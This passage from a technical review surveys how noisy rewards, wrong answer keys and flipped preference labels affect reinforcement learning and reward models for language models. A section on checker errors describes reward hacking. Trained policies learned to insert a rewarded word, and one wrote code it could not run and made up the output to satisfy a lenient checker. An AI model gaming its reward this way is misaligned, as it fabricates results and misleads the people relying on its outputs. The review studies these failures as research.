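A key of 15 pushes the policy towards the same wrong answer each time the question comes up. A key of 40 has no effect because none of the eight responses matches it, so they all get the same reward. Random reversals follow no pattern across questions, so they partly cancel.

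If the checker rewards a share ρ⁺ of wrong responses and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, the reward gap between correct and wrong responses is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. When both rates equal ε, J = 1 − 2ε. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analyses when random checker errors slow learning and when they reverse it. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the policy learns more slowly as J shrinks, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative.

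### Randomly reversed rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, on 57,000 maths problems, reversing the rewards of all responses to a random share of the problems. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, accuracy peaked at 75.9% without reversals and at 72.0% when rewards were reversed for 40% of the training problems. Training failed when the share reached 50%.

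The reward gap predicts this result. Reversing every reward in a group exactly reverses its update, so reversing 40% of groups leaves a fifth of the average update, and reversing 50% leaves nothing. The policy also had no chance to memorise wrong rewards, because training covered less than one pass through the data. The reported 150 steps of at most 128 questions cover no more than 19,200 of the 57,000 problems.

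Much of the noisy run's climb from 5% to 72%, which Lv and colleagues emphasise, probably came from the policy learning to present its answers in a form the checker could parse. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B already scored 41.6% before any training when given a different prompt.

In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "we know that" and "first I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the responses grew so long that they were cut off before the final answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly draws out reasoning that the model learned in pretraining.

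They also argue that reversing the rewards of single responses does little beyond slowing training. Gupta and Joshi report contrary evidence from Plesner and colleagues' study of programming tasks. Reversing the rewards of whole groups at rates of up to 15% lowered performance by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that single reversals create reward differences between responses that should be scored equally. If all eight responses in a group are correct, reversing every reward leaves them equal and produces no update, but reversing one gives that correct response an advantage of −2.65.

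### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues went further and replaced the correct rewards altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 points |
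| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

This is largely due to the model. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it had no way to run the code. Responses with code were right 61% of the time, while those without were right only 28% of the time. Training with a coin-toss reward raised the share with code to over 90%. Making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

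Shao and colleagues found that GRPO's clipping can make rewards assigned by coin toss push a model in one direction, even though such rewards favour neither right nor wrong answers. Clipping stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a set factor, often 1.2. A token with a probability of 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, while one with a probability of 85% can rise to 100% without reaching it. Random rewards can therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Without clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

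Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the spurious rewards or got worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise links gains from random rewards to what the starting model can already do with the information in a prompt.

Some of the gain may also come from memorised test questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the weaker rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

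Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They find that clipping makes a model's output more predictable but does not improve performance through that alone, and that spurious rewards can help even when the model has not memorised the questions. In a revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues add that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in ability. The cause of these gains remains unsettled, but they are poor evidence that wrong answers are harmless.

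### Many of the wrong answers were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used. In a sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and for others the checker had missed equivalent forms of the answer. They used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers and GPT-5 to compare them with the labels, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

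After training on this cleaned set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. As the share of wrong keys rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 points to 9.8.

The model trained on wrong answers still did slightly better than the starting model when given one attempt per question, but it was less likely to get at least one attempt right when given several. Training had concentrated its responses on answers it already tended to give, including wrong ones.

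Random answers did far more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answer keys with random integers between 1 and 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's. Most of these keys match no response and have no effect. When one of the 16 responses in a group matches by chance, its advantage is +3.9, while the other 15, including any correct ones, get −0.26. The policy may therefore have learned mainly from these chance matches.

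Both sides measured similar losses at moderate noise rates. Lv and colleagues found a drop of 3.8 points when rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, and Zhu and Kang found a drop of a little over three points on MATH-500 when 50% of the answer keys were wrong. Lv and colleagues call training robust because they compare their result with the starting model, while Zhu and Kang call noise destructive because they compare theirs with clean training.

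At the extremes, the type of noise explains the difference. Reversing the rewards on half of the questions also reverses half of the rewards for readable answers, so the policy learns nothing. But a key full of the model's own mistakes still rewards responses that contain a clear, plausible answer. Shao and colleagues had suggested that wrong keys work partly in this way, and rewarding any boxed answer gave a similar result, which supports their explanation.

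### Errors in a real dataset

Zhu and Kang also studied BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries that answer them. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original or the corrected version. Models trained on the corrected version were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate on a test set whose errors had also been corrected.

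This is the most realistic evidence of harm, and it involves larger models than the maths experiments. People made the errors, which were common enough to lower performance by far more than the few points lost at moderate noise rates. The true share of wrong rewards may have been below 62%, because the checker compares query results and a faulty query can return the right results.

### Wrong answers that the policy never gives

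A classifier learns from every wrong label, but in RLVR a wrong key misleads the policy only if some response matches it. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong key active if a response matches it and inactive otherwise. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems and, in one set of runs, replaced some of the keys with strings the model was unlikely to produce. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 44.5% with 10% of the keys replaced, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%, compared with 24.8% before training. The policy learns nothing from questions with inactive keys, which matters in such a small dataset.

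When half of the answer keys were wrong, the model's most common answers to the mislabelled questions at first became correct about as fast as its answers to the correctly labelled ones, but later they fell behind. Image classifiers go through a similar early phase.

Yang and colleagues use this phase to repair the key, replacing a stored answer with the policy's most common answer if that answer has been gaining share and has stayed the same over time. With 50% inactive keys, this raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the level reached with 10% inactive keys. Across noise rates from 10% to 90%, it raised accuracy on the maths benchmarks by an average of 3.6 points with inactive keys and 3.9 with active ones.

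Their proof assumes that the model initially assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong key. Shao and colleagues' data violate this assumption because their wrong keys are the answers the model gave most often. On such questions, the method would at first replace the wrong key with the same wrong answer.

### Correcting the rewards

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adapt the two-class correction of Natarajan and colleagues, which also underlies robust DPO. They replace each reward with

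corrected reward = (reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻),

so that its average over random errors equals the true reward. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Ordinary GRPO would undo this change when it divides by the standard deviation, so they mainly use Dr. GRPO, a variant without that step.

The table shows accuracy with 30% of wrong responses rewarded and 40% of correct ones rejected at random. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

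| Model and benchmark | No noise | Noise, uncorrected | Noise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

Under identical noise, one model lost almost no accuracy and another lost more than half. Qwen models are not always more robust than Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B failed at 30% reversals in Lv and colleagues' tests, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama model held up best here.

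These losses are much larger than those Lv and colleagues report, partly because the training setups differ. Unlike Lv and colleagues, El Mansouri and colleagues penalise drift from the starting model, and they prove that with a fixed penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles.

The penalty may also explain the correction's benefit more simply. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes ρ⁺ from the numerator, so the correction only divides every advantage by J. Multiplying the penalty by J and dividing the learning rate by J would have the same effect. With light noise, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues credit a regularising effect, but the original penalty may have been too strong. Tuning the penalty separately for each run could show which explanation is right.

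The correction also raised scores when a real reward model marked the responses, by 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming. The error rates were estimated by altering numbers in correct answers and counting how many of the altered answers the reward model accepted. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers, so the estimates could be too low.

Multiplying every update by the same positive number cannot help with a wrong key. If the key wrongly lists 15 as the answer, the reward gap on that question is negative, and the correction pushes the model harder towards 15. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction by Cai and colleagues, which they gave the true noise rate. They also tested four other recent algorithms that change how GRPO clips updates, selects groups or computes advantages. With 50% wrong keys, none of the five improved on plain GRPO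 by more than two points on all benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. Cai and colleagues' method did not help consistently on the uncorrected database queries either.

### Checker errors that a policy can exploit

Even with a perfect answer key, the checker that grades answers against it makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers.

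*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic checker errors on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a common format also mostly delayed it, because the policy learned to use another format.

Training suffered lasting damage when the checker accepted wrong answers for a reason the policy could learn. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, the policy soon earned a reward for almost every response and stopped improving. In other runs, the checker accepted any response containing a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

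When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the policy added it and kept calculating correctly. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, because the policy learns to produce the ones it accepts. Shao and colleagues had also rewarded responses containing "python", but their Qwen2.5-Math models got better at maths.

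## Can more data or a larger model make up for noise?

More data can make up for random errors, but the amount required rises steeply as the share of flipped labels nears 50%. A larger model helps mainly when better pretraining lets it learn the task from fewer labels, and in some experiments noise degraded larger models more than smaller ones. Neither more data nor a larger model reliably makes up for errors that follow a pattern.

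### The cost of random flips

Suppose labellers compare two kinds of response, A and B, which are nearly equal in quality. Count each label as +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. If a share p of the clean labels favours A, their average is μ = 2p − 1. Random flips at rate ε shrink this average to (1 − 2ε)μ. The chance error in an average of n such labels is about 1/√n, with or without flips, so

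signal / chance error = (1 − 2ε) × μ × √n.

To restore the ratio that clean labels would give, a developer has to multiply n by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate | Labels required, relative to clean ones | Clean labels that 100,000 noisy ones are worth | Labels left if someone removed every wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 64,000 | 90,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 36,000 | 80,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 16,000 | 70,000 |
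| 40% | 25 times | 4,000 | 60,000 |
| 45% | 100 times | 1,000 | 55,000 |

Wrong labels do much more harm than missing ones. If 30% of 100,000 labels are flipped, the 30,000 wrong labels cancel 30,000 correct ones, which leaves a net signal of 40,000. All 100,000 labels still contribute chance variation, so together they are worth only as much as 16,000 correct labels.

The factors multiply when errors come from independent sources. If 20% of the labels are already wrong and a second source flips 20% of all the labels at random, the developer needs 7.7 times as many labels (2.78 × 2.78) as with correct ones. Cleaning therefore helps most in the noisiest datasets. Lowering the error rate from 30% to 20% has the same effect as collecting 2.25 times as much data, while lowering it from 10% to zero has the same effect as collecting only 1.6 times as much.

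The formula is accurate only for close comparisons. When labellers split 60–40 on a pair, a lead of two standard deviations takes about 96 clean labels, or 621 with 30% flips, which is 6.5 times as many. For a 90–10 pair, it takes about 2 clean labels, or 35 with the same flip rate. The multiplier is larger for the 90–10 pair, but the 60–40 pair still needs far more labels.

### The same factor in proofs

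Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, derive the same factor from the variance of a noise-corrected loss and trace it to Angluin and Laird (1988). They then define data quality as Q = 1 − ε and approximate the value of the data by Q². This overstates the value of noisy data. At 10% flips, Q² implies that the data keep 81% of their value, while the exact formula gives 64%.

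The factor also appears in the analysis of robust DPO by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. To keep the policy's reward within Δ of the best possible, their bound asks for

n ≥ κd / [Δ²γ²β²(1 − 2ε)²]

preference pairs, up to a constant. Here d is the number of weights and β the drift penalty, κ is smaller when the starting model's responses are more varied, and γ is a lower limit on the slope of the logistic function. Setting ε = 0 gives the bound for plain DPO on clean labels, so noise multiplies the requirement by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

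The bound assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, in addition to the conditions mentioned earlier, such as a known flip rate and a policy in which only the last layer learns. It also gives a sufficient number of pairs, so fewer might be enough.

Pan and colleagues point out that real flip rates vary between pairs, which can help a developer who knows how reliable each pair is. Suppose half of the pairs have a 10% flip rate and the other half 30%. If training weights all pairs equally, the data keep 36% of their worth, the same as with 20% flips everywhere. If it weights each pair by its reliability, they keep 40%, the average of 64% and 16%. The gain is small here, but larger when some labels are close to random.

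### Up to 300,000 noisy comparisons

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has the most detailed test of how reward grows with noisy preference data. It sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores. In one version of the data, the response with the higher score was always labeled as preferred. In the other, each label was drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

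They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, in one pass through the data. For each new prompt, each model then chose the response it rated highest out of up to 8,192, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored that choice. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest true reward reached with any number of responses.

Their theory predicts that, with or without noise, this peak grows in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the measured peaks that a curve of this form explains.

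| Reward model | Noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.972 | not tested |

The trend held under noise, though the fit was looser. For the smallest model, a curve proportional to log M fitted the noisy results slightly better, with an R² of 0.954, so the exact form can't be determined from those results. R² also measures only how well the shape fits, and one curve can lie well below another of the same shape, so these figures don't show how much the noise reduced the reward.

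Noise averages out differently in the proof and the experiment. In the proof, the learner compares every pair within a set of responses. With 300,000 comparisons, the set has 774 responses and each is compared with the other 773, so the chance error in a response's share of wins is under two percentage points. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one comparison, so the noise could average out only if the reward model learned features that many responses shared.

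Extra data is also a weak remedy under a square-root-logarithmic law. If reward gains were exactly proportional to √(log M), cutting 300,000 comparisons to 30,000 would remove about 10% of the gain, and doubling them to 600,000 would add less than 3%. Noise that destroys most of the information in the labels would therefore reduce the gain only modestly, but making up the loss would take an enormous number of new labels.

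Shen and colleagues found similarly small gains from more data in existing preference datasets. A reward model reached 95% of its final accuracy with 10–25% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, though it needed at least half of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Accuracy on RewardBench, a broader test, often did not improve with more pairs and sometimes fell.

These figures allow a rough check of the formula. With 30% of its labels flipped, HH-RLHF should be worth as much as a clean dataset 16% of its size, so the models should keep around 95% of their accuracy. They kept between 79% and 93%, which suggests that the flips did more harm than the loss of information alone would explain. Some of the models may have begun to memorise the flipped labels.

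### Many cheap labels or fewer accurate ones

A developer with a fixed budget can use the formula to compare labellers. Suppose crowd workers charge $0.20 per label and mislabel a random 30% of pairs, while experts charge $1 and mislabel 10%. The budget is $10,000, and unlabelled pairs cost nothing.

| Purchase | Labelled pairs | Error rate | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd label per pair | 50,000 | 30% | 8,000 |
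| Majority of three crowd labels per pair | 16,667 | 21.6% | 5,400 |
| One expert label per pair | 10,000 | 10% | 6,400 |

Crowd labels are the better purchase, and using them on new pairs works better than checking the same pairs three times. But if the workers err on more than 32% of pairs instead of 30%, expert labels become the better purchase. Few developers know their error rates that precisely, since estimates for a single public dataset can differ by 20 points or more.

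Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, ran this comparison with real models. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small language model they had fine-tuned on each task. They priced accurate labels at $1 each and weak ones at $0.10. They then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on the accurate ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget. The table shows averages over three language-understanding tasks in yes/no form.

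| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, ten weak labels improved the model more than one accurate label. Weak labels were not worth buying with a large budget. With a medium budget, the best approach was to train on many weak labels first and then on some accurate ones. If 90% of the labels are weak, $257 buys roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 accurate ones, so about half of the money still goes to accurate labels.

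Random errors would not produce this reversal. If the same money buys ten times as many weak labels, accurate labels are the better purchase only when more than 34% of the weak ones are randomly flipped, whatever the budget. If the weak labels were more accurate than that, their errors must have followed patterns that Llama could learn, as one would expect of errors made by a model. Llama mostly learns the task from the first few hundred weak labels, but it also learns the small model's mistakes from later ones.

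Using the labels differently in training also helped. When Mallen and Belrose put two example questions with weak labels into each prompt, accuracy at a budget of $65 rose from 70% to 75%. The quality of those examples hardly affected accuracy, even though the quality of the fine-tuning labels had a large effect. At a budget of $257, buying accurate labels for the questions on which the partly trained model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, although that difference could be due to chance.

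The medical-imaging study *Good Enough?* (2025) also favours starting with cheap labels and finishing with accurate ones. It tested segmentation, in which a model outlines organs or tumours in a scan. Accurate labels were essential for models that went straight into use, but mattered far less for pretraining because later fine-tuning made up for the errors. The study concludes that having experts refine a huge pretraining dataset may not be worth the cost. Similarly, Patrini and colleagues got their best result on clothing photographs by training on a million noisy labels and then on 50,000 clean ones.

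Khan and Misri measured how many clean examples their text classifier needed to match its accuracy after training on noisy ones. They fitted a curve of accuracy against the number of clean training examples, then compared the classifier's accuracy after noisy training with that curve.

| Training examples | Errors | Accuracy | Equivalent clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,413 | 20%, symmetric | 79.7% | 481 (34%) |
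| 2,818 | 20%, symmetric | 83.5% | 1,098 (39%) |
| 2,818 | 20%, moved to the most confusable option | 79.4% | 455 (16%) |

The first two rates are close to the 36% that the formula gives for two-way labels. They should have been higher, because many of the questions had more than two options, and errors spread over several options should do less harm. When every wrong label was the most confusable option, the examples were worth less than half as much as with symmetric errors. Each row comes from a single run, so the exact rates are uncertain.

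Adding more noisy examples partly made up for symmetric errors. To reach 82% accuracy, the classifier needed about 860 clean examples or 2,150 with 20% noise, which is 2.5 times as many. It did not reach 84% even with all 2,818 noisy examples, while about 1,230 clean ones were enough.

### Conflicting results on model size

Experiments on model size disagree, even when the noise is of the same kind.

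| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Less affected by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu: flip rate that halves the reward margin | 86 million parameters: 16.3% | 2 billion: 32.6% | Larger |
| Shen and colleagues: accuracy kept on HH-RLHF with 30% flips | 350 million: 88.6% | 7 billion: 78.9% | Smaller |
| El Mansouri and colleagues: points lost on MATH with random reward errors | 1.7 billion: 14.7 | 4 billion: 27.3 | Smaller |
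| Burns and colleagues: copying a weak supervisor's mistakes | Copied more | Copied fewer | Larger |

Parameter count is a poor explanation for these results because other things changed with it. The first two tests compared models with different architectures and pretraining. The last two each compared models within one family, but larger models in a family usually get more pretraining too.

Label noise tends to be more harmful when a network has more capacity, the ability to fit arbitrary labels, because the network can memorise more wrong labels if training runs long enough. Because of double descent, a medium-sized network can do worse than both smaller and larger ones. Capacity matters much less when training stops after one pass, as it did in Wu's experiment.

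Pretraining helps because a model that already represents the task well needs fewer labels. In Mallen and Belrose's tests on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 256 or 1,024 accurate examples brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably do the same for the 8-billion-parameter version. Smaller models therefore gained more from a large number of cheap labels.

A better pretrained model can offset label noise because it needs fewer labels to begin with, even though noise multiplies that number by the same factor. Suppose a small model needs 10,000 clean labels and a better pretrained one needs 2,500. If 30% of labels are flipped, both need 6.25 times as many, or 62,500 and 15,625. The better pretrained model can therefore learn from a noisy dataset that is far too small for the other model.

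Shen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of pretraining by comparing Llama 2 Chat with the base model of the same size. The chat model tolerated flipped preference labels in HH-RLHF much better, probably because it had already trained on part of that dataset.

Khan and Misri trained their pretrained encoder and a simple word-pattern classifier on identical wrong labels. The two were about equally accurate when trained on the full clean dataset. With 20% symmetric noise, which spreads errors evenly across the other classes, the encoder lost 3.4 points and the simple classifier lost 6.9. When each wrong label was instead the class most easily confused with the correct one, they lost 7.4 and 10.1 points. Pretraining therefore halved the loss from symmetric noise but reduced the loss from these more confusable errors by only about a quarter.

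Extra epochs can't replace extra labels, because the square law applies to the number of independent labels and a second pass through the data repeats the same errors. Even with clean labels, training on 143 examples for 54 epochs instead of 4 raised the accuracy of Khan and Misri's model by only 1.9 points, which could be chance, while its calibration error rose from 6.7% to 20.6%. A fair test of model size would therefore keep the pretraining data, labels and number of epochs the same, and compare each model's result with its own result on clean labels.

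### How far a larger model can compensate

Subramanyam and colleagues propose a formula for pretraining loss that puts model size and data quality in separate terms:

loss = A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^c) + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Q the quality of the data, with Q = 1 for clean data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. A larger model lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so it can offset poor data only until the first term reaches zero.

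With the constants for clean data from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on the Chinchilla scaling law, a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss term of 0.35 for model size and 0.54 for data. If noise halves the effective amount of data, a model about three times as large makes up for it. If noise leaves a quarter, the model has to be about 40 times as large. Flipping 30% of two-way labels leaves 16%, which raises the data term by 0.36. No model is large enough to make up for that, because increasing model size can lower the loss by at most 0.35.

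The calculation illustrates the limit but does not predict how much noise harms real pretraining. Subramanyam and colleagues corrupted text for translation and next-word prediction, and found that the effective amount of data fell by a smaller proportion than quality did. One likely reason is that next-word prediction has tens of thousands of possible answers, so random errors rarely make a wrong word more common than the right one.

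### Errors that remain at any scale

The square law works because random errors average to zero, so a larger sample brings the average label closer to a scaled-down version of the true value. A bias that labellers share shifts that average. Suppose unbiased labellers prefer the better of two kinds of response 55% of the time. The majority of 100 such labels then has about an 84% chance of being right. If a shared preference for long answers lowers the figure from 55% to 49%, adding labels makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of 10,000 is wrong about 98% of the time.

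A larger model is still vulnerable to label noise, because the training loss rewards it for predicting the labels, even when they are wrong. Its better grasp of the task can help it avoid a supervisor's mistakes, as it did for the largest student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments. But a larger model can also detect subtler habits of the people who label the data, and on ImageNet the larger networks reproduced more of the systematic errors.
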